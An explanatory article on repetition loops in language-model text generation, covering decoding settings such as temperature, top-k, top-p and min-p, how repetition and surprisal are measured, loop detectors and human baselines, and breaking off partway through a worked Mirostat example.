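# Repetition loops in neural text generation: how decoding settings and model size affect repeated words and repeated sentences

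## What is a repetition loop, and how does a language model choose its next word?

A repetition loop occurs when a language model generates the same span of text repeatedly, with nothing in between, often until it reaches its output limit. The repeated span is called the loop unit, and it can be a single word, a sentence or a line of code. Loops are the most noticeable form of degeneration, in which generated text becomes repetitive, bland or incoherent.

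In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) give a short example of a repetition loop. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a paragraph about the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing in 1943, and the model continued it for 200 tokens. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. The continuation starts passably, with some invented history of naval codes. The model then writes a sentence that begins "Turing's work on the cipher was based on the algorithm", a shortened version of that sentence, and the full sentence twice more. It is partway through a fourth full copy when it reaches 200 tokens.

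Repetition in generated text became a widely known problem between 2018 and 2020. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, listed repetitive text first among the model's failures. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) made the broader problem, which it called degeneration, a research subject. Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), it became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that current open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) can also loop when they write structured data or call other software, repeating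 a line until they reach their token limit.

### One token at a time

A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four tokens. The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. In the example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

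A separate rule picks one token from this distribution. If it picks "all", the program appends "all" to the context and runs the model again. This time, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit. This basic procedure never revises earlier tokens.

Loops are possible because the text a model writes becomes part of its input. Once GPT-2 had written its sentence about the cipher twice, its context was a paragraph about Shannon and Turing followed by a repeated sentence, and a plausible continuation of such text is the same sentence again. Each further copy is more evidence that the sentence will repeat.

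Each new token lengthens the context, so a model in a repetition loop doesn't receive the same input twice, unlike a deterministic program that keeps returning to the same state. For the loop to continue, the model has to keep giving the repeating token a high probability as each round adds another copy of the repeated text to the context, and the rule that picks the next token has to keep choosing it.

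### The rules for picking a token

Decoding is the process of picking tokens. To compare the common decoding rules on a single distribution, suppose the context ends in "Turing's work on the" and the vocabulary holds five tokens, with these invented probabilities: "cipher" 0.50, "code" 0.30, "machine" 0.125, "project" 0.055 and "garden" 0.02.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "cipher", so it produces the same text every time it runs on the same context. Jurafsky and Martin note that because the tokens it picks are by definition the most predictable, the text is generic and often repetitive.

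Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, scores the results by their total probability and keeps the best ones for the next step. Suppose the two most likely first tokens are "cipher", with probability 0.5, and "code", with probability 0.3. A beam width of two keeps both. If the most likely token after "cipher" has probability 0.4 and the most likely after "code" has 0.9, the two-token texts score 0.20 and 0.27, so the text starting with "code" now ranks first. Greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of one, would have kept only "cipher" after the first step.

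A better search does not always produce better text. Beam search works well in translation, where the input determines most of what the output must contain, but it works poorly in open-ended writing. When Holtzman and colleagues ran a larger GPT-2 with a beam width of 32, the continuation still degenerated into repetition. The long texts to which a model assigns the highest probability are often repetitive.

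The model can instead draw the token at random according to its probability, so that "cipher" comes up half the time and "garden" one time in fifty. This is called pure sampling. Its weakness is the tail of the distribution, which in a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely in a given context. Together they have enough probability that a long text will include some of them, and after an odd token the model has to continue from an odd context. In an example from Basu and colleagues with the same opening paragraph and no truncation, GPT-2 did not loop, but within 200 tokens it wrote "Jim Gilmore and its wife".

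Most settings in use today therefore modify pure sampling. Temperature changes the probabilities without ruling out any word. The program divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, this squares the five probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09, 0.0156, 0.0030 and 0.0004. Dividing by their sum, 0.359, gives "cipher" a probability of 0.70 and "garden" about 0.001. At T = 2, the program takes square roots instead, and after rescaling, "cipher" drops to 0.36 and "garden" rises to 0.07. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

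Truncation sampling removes the improbable tokens outright and rescales what is left. Three versions matter here:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only "cipher" and "code" remain.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 it needs three tokens, because 0.50 and 0.30 make only 0.80 and "machine" brings the sum to 0.925.
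- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 the bar stands at 0.05, so "project" survives and "garden" does not.

| Setting | cipher | code | machine | project | garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.696 | 0.251 | 0.044 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
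| Temperature 2 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.178 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.541 | 0.324 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.306 | 0.128 | 0.056 | 0 |

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because no single k suits every context. After some phrases, hundreds of nouns are plausible, and a small k excludes most of them. When only one or two tokens make sense, a large k includes wrong ones, and rescaling then raises their probability. Top-p keeps more or fewer tokens as the distribution changes.

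Min-p is a later method, introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) for use at high temperatures. The paper recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of its examples, a sentence about rainbows breaks off at "dispersion of", and the probability of "light" as the next word falls from 98.3% at temperature 1 to 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p still admits "water", "moisture" and "a", while min-p admits only "light" and "sunlight".

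The row for p = 0.4 covers the setting Basu and colleagues used for the opening example. Wherever one token holds 40% or more of the probability, top-p at 0.4 keeps only that token and behaves exactly like greedy decoding. It chooses at random only where no token reaches that share. Those random choices still changed the output. A second sample with the same paragraph and setting produced different text, repeating a sentence about the FBI almost word for word before moving on.

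Programs also differ in the order in which they apply these steps, so two people can report identical settings but sample from different sets of tokens. Published settings tend to leave this order out. Chen and Wang note that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, truncates before applying temperature, whereas the transformers software library applies temperature first. With temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9 on the invented distribution, truncating first keeps "cipher", "code" and "machine", and "machine" ends up with a probability of about 0.044. Applying temperature first raises the combined probability of "cipher" and "code" to 0.947, so top-p removes "machine".

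### Surprisal, cross-entropy rate and perplexity

Surprisal measures how unpredictable a token is to the model, which lets us compare loops with other text. A token's surprisal, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits.

The average surprisal per token over a finite text estimates its cross-entropy rate. If a text has two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1 and 3 bits, and the average is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this average, here 4, so the text was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result, since 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 and the square root of 16 is 4.

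This calculation uses probabilities from the model's full distribution, before any temperature or truncation. With top-p at 0.4, the sampler always picks "cipher", but the surprisal of "cipher" is still 1 bit because the model gave it a probability of 0.50. If the calculation used the sampler's adjusted probabilities instead, every greedy text would score zero, and surprisal could not distinguish one from another. On the invented distribution, the average surprisal per step is 1 bit for greedy decoding, 1.51 bits for top-p at 0.9, 1.74 bits for pure sampling, and 2.27 bits for sampling at temperature 2.

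GPT-2's looping text about Turing averaged 1.47 bits per token, a perplexity of about 2.8. The text that drifted into nonsense under pure sampling averaged 6.34 bits, a perplexity of 81, and the original human continuation of the paragraph averaged 5.29 bits, a perplexity of 39. These are single samples from one small model, so readers should not rely much on the exact values. The average for the looping text also combines higher surprisal early on with much lower surprisal once the repetition took over. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that split text in the same way.

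### Repeated words and repeated sentences

All prose repeats words. The human continuation that Basu and colleagues print, an ordinary encyclopedic passage on Shannon's war work, contains "the" thirteen times and "the problem" three times, but it never repeats a sentence. English prose needs articles, pronouns and conjunctions, and a passage about fire control has to use the term repeatedly. Writers seldom repeat a whole sentence a line later, though they do so deliberately in songs and legal forms.

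*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) measures both kinds of repetition. In human text, 49% of words had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 62% of the model's single most probable next words. The gap was much larger for n-grams, which are runs of several consecutive tokens. About 0.5% of n-grams were repeats in human continuations, compared with 43% in the model's continuations under greedy decoding.

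A decoder should therefore repeat some words but rarely repeat whole sentences. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people don't often repeat whole sentences because they avoid stating the obvious, which keeps human text from staying highly predictable for many words in a row. A model that assigns probabilities one word at a time, with no plan for the text as a whole, has trouble capturing that habit.

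## How is repetition counted?

The usual count takes every run of n consecutive tokens in a text and finds what share of them are repeats. Basu and colleagues call this percentage n-gram repetition:

percentage n-gram repetition = 100 × (1 − number of distinct n-grams / number of all n-grams)

When n = 1, the formula counts single tokens, so it measures word-level repetition. Larger values of n approximate sentence-level repetition because a run of, for example, six tokens rarely repeats unless much of the sentence does too.

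### Two texts of twelve tokens

These two invented texts each have 12 tokens, counting the full stop as a token. The first is "the cat sat ." written three times, and the second is "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the bird ."

The looping text has 4 distinct tokens out of 12, so its score at n = 1 is 100 × (1 − 4/12), or 66.7%. It contains nine 4-grams, one starting at each of the first nine tokens, but only four are distinct: "the cat sat .", "cat sat . the", "sat . the cat" and ". the cat sat". Its score at n = 4 is therefore 100 × (1 − 4/9), or 55.6%. The other text scores 41.7% at n = 1, because 7 of its 12 tokens are distinct, and 0% at n = 4, because its nine 4-grams are all different.

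| n | "the cat sat ." three times | "the cat saw the dog and ..." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 42.9% | 0% |

The two texts' single-token scores are only 25 points apart, though one text is a loop and the other is a clumsy but ordinary sentence. Scores based on runs of three or more tokens separate them completely.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any loop. A text of N tokens contains N − n + 1 n-grams. If the loop unit has P tokens, the n-gram that starts at one position comes back P positions later, so the text contains only P different ones. As a fraction, its score is

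1 − P / (N − n + 1)

This is exact when no n-gram occurs twice within one pass of the loop. If one does, as "the" often does at n = 1, the score is higher. A 200-token text that repeats one 20-token sentence ten times scores 89.7% at n = 6.

Most generations start well and loop later, which lowers the score. Suppose a 200-token text opens with 100 tokens that contain no repeated 6-gram and continues with five copies of a 20-token sentence. It scores 38.5%. A 200-token text also scores 38.5% if an 80-token passage occurs in it twice with 40 other tokens in between, as a long refrain might. Only the first text is a loop, so interpreting a middling score requires reading the text.

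### Why only texts of equal length compare

The repetition score of good prose also rises as the text gets longer, because writers keep reusing earlier words and introduce new ones less often. The first five tokens of the second cat text, "the cat saw the dog", score 20% at n = 1, and the full twelve score 41.7%, although the writing gets no worse.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows how length affects diversity scores for real news text. It scores 500 articles, averaging 452 words, and separately scores the first three sentences of each, averaging 76 words. Its n-gram diversity score adds up the share of distinct n-grams for n from 1 to 4, so a collection with no repeats would score 4. The openings score 3.04 and the full articles 2.64. Since the openings are part of the articles, the full articles look more repetitive mainly because they are longer.

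The paper's remedy is to cut every text to the length of the shortest before counting. That works within one study, but anyone who later adds a source of shorter texts has to recompute all the earlier scores, which is impossible if the original outputs are gone. Another remedy is to count within a fixed-size window, slide the window along the text and average the results.

Length distorts loop scores too. The repeated 20-token sentence that scores 89.7% over 200 tokens scores 98.0% over 1,000. A text can also score low because it stopped early. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search seemed to loop less with wider beams, which they attributed largely to shorter outputs.

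### Other measures of repetition

Welleck and colleagues call the same count seq-rep-n and write it as a fraction between 0 and 1. They compute it for each continuation, excluding the prompt, and then average the results. An average of 0.44 could therefore mean that every continuation repeats itself moderately, or that half of them loop almost from the start. They count whole words, whereas Basu and colleagues count GPT-2's tokens, some of which are pieces of words. A 4-gram can therefore be a shorter stretch of text in the Basu study.

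Their measure rep/ℓ doesn't require the model to generate text. The researchers feed the model human writing and check, at each position, whether the model's most probable next token already occurs among the previous ℓ tokens. Often the human writer repeated that token too, so a companion measure, wrep/ℓ, counts only the repeats that differ from what the human wrote. Roughly 62% of all predictions were repeats and 35% were wrong repeats, so more than a third of the repeats matched the human text.

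None of these counts requires the copies to be next to each other, as they are in a loop. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, define three that do:

- Consecutive word repetition is the share of words identical to the word just before.
- Consecutive phrase repetition, for phrases of k words, is the share of positions at which the last k words match the k words before them.
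- Consecutive sentence repetition is the share of sentences identical to the previous sentence, after splitting the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.

The looping cat text scores 0% for words, 100% for four-token phrases and 100% for sentences. The refrain that occurs twice with other text in between scores 0% on all three measures, as it should. But the result depends on the length of the unit being compared. If a model alternates between two sentences, no sentence equals the one before it, so the sentence score is zero. The sentence score can also miss a loop of table rows or program code, which may contain no sentence-ending marks.

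Compression can measure repetition without a choice of n. A program such as gzip replaces a string that occurred recently with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* divides the original size by the compressed size and gets 2.6 for the news articles and 2.3 for short human summaries of them. The paper recommends this ratio because it is fast to compute and correlates strongly with most of the slower n-gram scores, but text length also affects it.

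*LoopGuard* (2026) describes a system that detects loops while a model is writing. It uses the inverse ratio, compressed size divided by original size. One warning sign is a value below 0.12, meaning the text shrank to less than an eighth of its size. Another is that fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct. If all the tokens in a loop unit differ, a stretch of pure looping falls below 20% once it contains more than five copies of the unit. The system also requires new material to be scarce for four steps in a row, so that a brief repetition doesn't trigger it.

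Many diversity scores measure how much a model's separate outputs resemble each other, not how much each output repeats itself. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how much each text overlaps in n-grams with the model's other texts. A model that gave 500 users the same fluent paragraph would do very badly on Self-BLEU, even though the paragraph contained no loops. The gzip ratio captures both kinds of repetition when researchers join all the outputs into one file before compressing them, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* does.

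### Loop detectors

To measure how often a model loops, researchers need a rule for deciding whether each response counts as looping, and these rules differ considerably. Pipis and colleagues, who study reasoning models, count a response as looping if any 30-gram occurs in it at least 20 times. They lower the threshold to 10 for ordinary chat models, whose responses are shorter. Chen and Wang look for a span of at least 4 tokens that occurs at least 5 times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens in total. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses a more sensitive rule to find where a loop starts, and this rule also requires at least 50 tokens of normal text before the loop.

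The table also includes the older rule of Holtzman and colleagues. The table's last two columns follow from the definitions and the length of text each study allowed.

| Detector | What counts as a loop | Looping tokens needed, for a 20-token unit | Longest unit it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | a phrase of 2 or more tokens, at least 3 times in a row at the end of the text | 60 | 66 tokens |
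| *Rewriting or Reweighting?* | a 10-gram at least 3 times within 100 tokens, at equal distances | 50 | about 45 tokens |
| Chen and Wang | a span of 4 or more tokens, at least 5 times in a row, covering 60 tokens | 100 | 400 tokens |
| Pipis and colleagues | any 30-gram at least 20 times | 410 | about 1,580 tokens |

Whether GPT-2's continuation about Turing counts as a loop depends on the rule. The text stops partway through a copy of its sentence, and the stretch from "the algorithm" in one copy to "based on" in the next occurs three times in a row at the end. That is just enough to count as a loop under the rule of Holtzman and colleagues, but not under the rules of Chen and Wang or Pipis and colleagues.

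Pipis and colleagues found that small changes to their threshold made little difference to their results. But when they counted any 10-gram that occurred 10 times as a loop, the looping rate of QwQ-32B, a large reasoning model, rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra responses and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. A loose rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 under their original rule (30% against 49%), but more under the loose one (84% against 74%).

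Chen and Wang ran a similar check on 1,780 responses generated with the settings that the models' developers recommend. They counted 309 loops when they required 3 copies and 30 tokens, 233 under their own rule, and 169 when they required 10 copies and 150 tokens. The looping rate for the same responses was therefore 17%, 13% or 9%, depending on the rule. A looping rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind it, and rates from papers with different rules should not be compared directly.

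Each rule misses some repetition. The rule from Pipis and colleagues doesn't count a response in which the model repeats a sentence ten times and then recovers, which is reasonable if the concern is responses that never end. It also doesn't require the copies to be adjacent, so it could count a long document with the same 30-token header on every page as a loop. Chen and Wang's rule requires adjacent copies but ignores units longer than 400 tokens. The equal-distance condition in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* neatly excludes an expression that recurs at irregular intervals in a derivation, but it misses any unit longer than about 45 tokens.

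Three of the four rules in the table can miss a loop that contains a counter. Suppose a model repeats the same 15-token line but numbers the lines 1, 2, 3 and so on. No 30-gram recurs, because each one contains at least one line number, and no two adjacent lines are identical. Only the rule in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* can still detect the loop, because the same 10-grams recur in each line at equal distances. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports similar output, in which the line number and the last word of each line changed but the phrase between them did not. Its main detector, which looks for an exact cycle of 5 to 40 tokens, missed this loop. A second check caught it by looking for a string of 8 to 120 characters that occurs at least four times in a row at the end of the output. The paper also has a separate category for numbered lists that collapse into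 repetition.

Detectors also flag repetition that the user requested. Some of Chen and Wang's test prompts are instructions to copy a sentence eight times, and a correct answer meets their definition of a loop if the sentence has at least eight tokens. A rule that checks only the response cannot distinguish requested repetition from an unintended loop.

### Loops that change their wording

The most serious gap is loops that paraphrase instead of repeating the exact words. Pipis and colleagues print two responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B to problems from a high-school mathematics contest. In one problem, twelve letters form six pairs, each written in alphabetical order. For most of a paragraph, the model keeps explaining in slightly different words that a word consists of its two letters in order. It then restates the problem several times and returns to the pairs before it starts repeating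 itself exactly.

The other problem concerns eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model makes progress until a mistake leads it to a contradiction. It starts the analysis again, makes the same mistake, reaches the same contradiction, and repeats the whole argument about five more times. A reader would immediately call this a loop, but a 30-gram count detects little of the repetition because the wording varies and each round is long.

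Looping rates based on exact copies are therefore lower bounds on how often models repeat themselves in wording or meaning, and they also place the start of a loop too late. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that a reasoning model's argument tends to become circular in meaning before its text repeats. The change is visible in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. The paper trains a predictor on these states and adds up its scores as the response grows. It raises an alarm when the running total departs from what is expected based on 50 non-looping responses, which happens well before the text repeats exactly.

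This approach requires access to the model's internals. It is designed to predict exact repetition, so it is less clear how well it would work on an argument that is circular but never repeats its words. It also excludes loops of digits, since a calculation may need them. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats 142857 indefinitely, so a model that repeats those digits when writing it out is correct.

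Repetition could also be measured by comparing the meaning of passages. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* includes such a score, based on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. In its news test, three human and six machine sources all scored between 0.667 and 0.702, and the paper concludes that the score does not separate human from machine text. That test compared separate summaries, not successive passages of one response, so it doesn't rule out using meaning to detect repetition within a response. For now, the most dependable way to detect a paraphrasing loop is for a person to read the output.

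### What human text scores

Each of these numbers should be compared with a human baseline. The baselines below come from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, except the last, which comes from web pages.

| Measure | Human text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Next word already occurs in the recent text | 49% | Welleck and colleagues |
| Repeated 4-grams in a 100-word continuation | 0.6% | Welleck and colleagues |
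| The same measure | 1.1% | Xu and colleagues |
| Sentence identical to the one before | 0.02% | Xu and colleagues |
| Text ends in a phrase that occurs 3 or more times in a row | 0.28% | Holtzman and colleagues |

A rate of 0.02% is one sentence in 5,000. The two 4-gram figures differ by nearly a factor of two, although both teams used the same corpus and the same length, so it is safer to compute a baseline on one's own test texts than to borrow one. The figure for web pages is probably a little high for human writing, since text collected from the web can include menus and other leftover page layout.

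The target repetition rate is therefore close to zero for whole sentences but much higher for single words. A text with 0% repetition at n = 1 could not use any word or punctuation mark twice, including the full stop. Xu and colleagues conclude that a good model's scores should be close to those of human text, so a score can also be too low. They tested a model trained with the method of Welleck and colleagues, which lowers the probability of repeats. With top-k sampling, 0.09% of its 4-grams were repeats, less than a tenth of the human rate.

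Text with little repetition can also be bad. With greedy decoding, that same model had the fewest repeats of the five that Xu and colleagues compared, but its continuations usually had little to do with the prompt. They detected this with MAUVE, which estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close a collection of model texts is to a collection of human texts. It approximates the divergence between the two distributions, so text that drifts off topic or never varies should lower the score even if it contains no repeated n-gram. The model scored 0.48, while a model with almost three times as many repeated 4-grams scored 0.77. However, MAUVE scores whole collections, so it can't show whether a particular response loops.

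Human ratings capture some problems that the counts miss, such as an argument that goes in circles or leaves its topic. Basu and colleagues had 43 people rate texts from 1 to 7 for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and guess whether a person or a machine had written each one. All the texts continued a single passage, which limits how far the ratings generalise. Welleck and colleagues showed people two continuations of the same prompt and asked which was more natural. Paid online workers preferred the team's best model to top-p sampling from a standard model 59% of the time, while language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

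Raters who see one text at a time also can't tell that a model writes nearly the same thing for everyone, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cites earlier findings that people confuse how varied a text is with how good it is. Holtzman and colleagues therefore used a combined score called HUSE. A simple classifier is trained to distinguish human texts from model texts using only the probability the language model gave each text and how typical human raters found it. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the higher the score. Pure sampling ended in a loop in 0.22% of texts, slightly less often than people do, but scored only 0.67 on HUSE. Top-p sampling at 0.95 looped in 0.36% of texts and scored 0.97.

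## How do temperature, top-k and top-p change how surprising the text is?

GPT-2's looping text about Turing had a much lower average surprisal than the human continuation. Temperature, top-k and top-p all change this average by changing how often the sampler picks low-ranked tokens, but they do so in different ways, and none of them sets the average directly.

### Surprisal under Zipf's law

Basu and colleagues calculated the effect of each setting by assuming that next-token probabilities follow Zipf's law. The law describes word counts in large bodies of text: the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In its general form, the word of rank k in a vocabulary of N words has probability

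p(k) = 1 / (k^s × H(N,s))

The exponent s controls how quickly the probabilities fall, and in human languages it is close to 1. H(N,s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... + 1/N^s, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of p(k) gives the surprisal of the word of rank k:

surprisal(k) = s log k + log H(N,s)

With s = 1 and N = 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, H(N,s) is 11.4. The top-ranked token has a probability of 1/11.4, or 8.8%, and a surprisal of 3.5 bits. Each doubling of the rank adds one bit, so surprisal rises to 6.8 bits at rank 10, 10.2 at rank 100 and 13.5 at rank 1,000.

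The slope of this curve is s/(k ln 2) bits per rank. (The paper prints s/k, which is the slope in natural-log units.) It is 1.44 bits at rank 1, 0.14 at rank 10, and 0.0014 at rank 1,000. Moving one place down the ranking therefore increases surprise much more near the top than further down.

### Why k and p behave differently

A top-k sampler draws from the whole list it keeps, so the average surprisal depends on every token in the list, weighted by how often the sampler picks it. Under Zipf's law the average is

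(s / H(k,s)) × (sum of (log i) / i^s for i from 1 to k) + log H(N,s)

The same formula works for top-p once we know how many tokens a given p keeps. The table shows the results for s = 1 and N = 50,000.

| Setting | Tokens kept | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 100 | 6.4 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.1 |
| Top-k, k = 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.8 |
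| Top-p, p = 0.2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 54 | 6.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 524 | 7.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 5,117 | 9.3 |
| Pure sampling | 50,000 | 10.9 |

In top-k sampling, raising k from 1 to 100 adds 2.9 bits of surprise, while raising it from 1,000 to 1,100 adds only about 0.07 bits. The effect shrinks as k grows because each added token is rarer and only slightly more surprising than the one before it.

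With top-p sampling, surprisal rises almost linearly with p, by about 1.6 bits per 0.2 in this example. Each further 0.2 of probability has to come from rarer tokens, so it takes about ten times as many of them (5, then 54, then 524). Each tenfold increase in the length of the token list adds roughly the same number of bits.

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T, which changes the Zipf exponent from s to s/T. At T = 0.5 the exponent doubles from 1 to 2, and the top token's probability rises from 8.8% to 61%. The average surprisal, still calculated from the original distribution, falls from 10.9 bits per token to 4.3. At T = 2 the exponent is 0.5 and the average rises to 16.3 bits.

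These values are far too high for a real model. Pure sampling from the small GPT-2 averages around 5.4 bits, about half of what the formula predicts. Zipf's law describes a whole body of text, whereas in a given context a model often gives most of the probability to a few tokens. A larger exponent only partly closes the gap. *Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same Zipf assumption and puts the exponent for language models between 1.05 and 1.20, but even at 1.20 the formula gives 7.8 bits. The analysis is useful for the shape of the curves, but not for predicting which k or p will produce a given surprisal.

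### What GPT-2 did

Basu and colleagues tested the predictions on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. For each value of k or p, they generated four 200-token texts from the same context and measured the cross-entropy rate of each. As predicted, the rate rose steeply with k and then leveled off, and it was nearly linear in p.

The measurements also varied a lot at a fixed setting. The two texts at p = 0.4 from the Turing paragraph averaged 1.47 and 1.89 bits, so the random draws alone made the second 28% more surprising than the first. The nonsensical text from pure sampling averaged 6.34 bits, almost one bit above the usual level for that setting. When the researchers later needed top-p texts at 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits, they had to try several values of p and resample until they got texts at those levels. The final texts used p = 0.56, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95.

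Top-k is also hard to set for a particular level of surprisal, because only a narrow range of k allows fine control. Below that range, a slight change in k shifts surprisal considerably, and above it, even a big change has little effect.

### Two traps in longer texts

Basu and colleagues also tracked how the average cross-entropy rate changed as texts grew longer, using ten 900-token texts at each setting, again generated from one context. With small values of k or p, the rate kept falling and repetition increased, which they call the boredom trap. With large values, the rate kept rising and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. At some moderate values, found by trial and error, the rate levelled off, as it did in the human continuation.

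Both traps are feedback effects. In the looping text about Turing, surprisal drops sharply as the copies accumulate, and a narrow sampler seldom picks a token that breaks the pattern. With a wide sampler, an odd token flattens the model's distribution over the next token, which makes another odd token more likely.

A much larger study has since confirmed the upward drift seen in those ten texts from one small model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested 19 base models, meaning models without instruction tuning, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens, using pure sampling. The paper compared each model's average surprisal at each position in its own text with its average surprisal at the same position in human text. Surprisal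 rose with length in the models' own text, in every model family and on all three kinds of text, but stayed flat or declined slightly in human text.

Larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones on prose. The fitted curves imply that making a model a hundred times larger reduces its excess surprisal by only about 20% on the two prose datasets, but by about three quarters on code. Cao and colleagues offer an explanation that also depends on a Zipf exponent. They suppose that a model goes off track whenever it generates something that occurred only once in its training data. If frequencies follow a Zipf law with exponent s, the chance of this at each step shrinks with the amount of training data m as m^(1/s − 1). With s = 1.5, which they measured for code, a thousand times more data makes it ten times less likely. With s = 1.1, close to their value for stories, the same increase reduces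 the chance by slightly less than half. The match between this simple explanation and the measurements is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say more are needed.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect accuracy alone to solve the problem. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a 2020 result that a model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution of text and still, in the worst case, drift without limit as its output grows.

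Lowering the temperature reduces the drift. Cao and colleagues tried values from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that the temperature at which a model's average surprisal matched that of human text was similar for large and small models. Lowering the temperature also reduces diversity, which they measured by how much probability the adjusted model still gives to human writing. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, has similar effects on both surprisal and diversity. In the largest models, it makes the output less surprising than human text. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so they are more likely to encounter text that is too predictable than the confusion trap, at least at ordinary temperatures.

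### Mirostat: controlling surprisal by feedback

Since no fixed k or p holds surprisal steady, Basu and colleagues proposed a sampler that adjusts itself as it goes, much as a thermostat does. They named it Mirostat, from the Latin *mirum*, surprise. The user chooses a target surprisal, and the sampler widens or narrows its list of candidates after every token. The simpler of the two main versions, Mirostat 2, works like this:

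1. Choose a target and set the cutoff to twice the target.
2. Discard every token whose surprisal is above the cutoff.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token.
4. Subtract the target from the surprisal of the drawn token. This is the error.
5. Multiply the error by a learning rate, subtract the result from the cutoff, and return to step 2.

The cutoff starts at twice the target because it sets the maximum surprise for any single token, and the average surprise of the tokens below it is much lower.

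The invented distribution from earlier illustrates the feedback. Its surprisals are 1 bit for "cipher", 1.74 for "code", 3 for "machine", 4.18 for "project" and 5.64 for "garden". In this example, the target is 1.6 bits, the learning rate is 0.5 and, for simplicity, the model gives the same distribution at every step.

The first cutoff is 3.2 bits, which leaves "cipher", "code" and "machine". If the sampler draws "machine", which has a surprisal of 3 bits, the error is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 bits, and the new cutoff is 3.2 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 2.5 bits.

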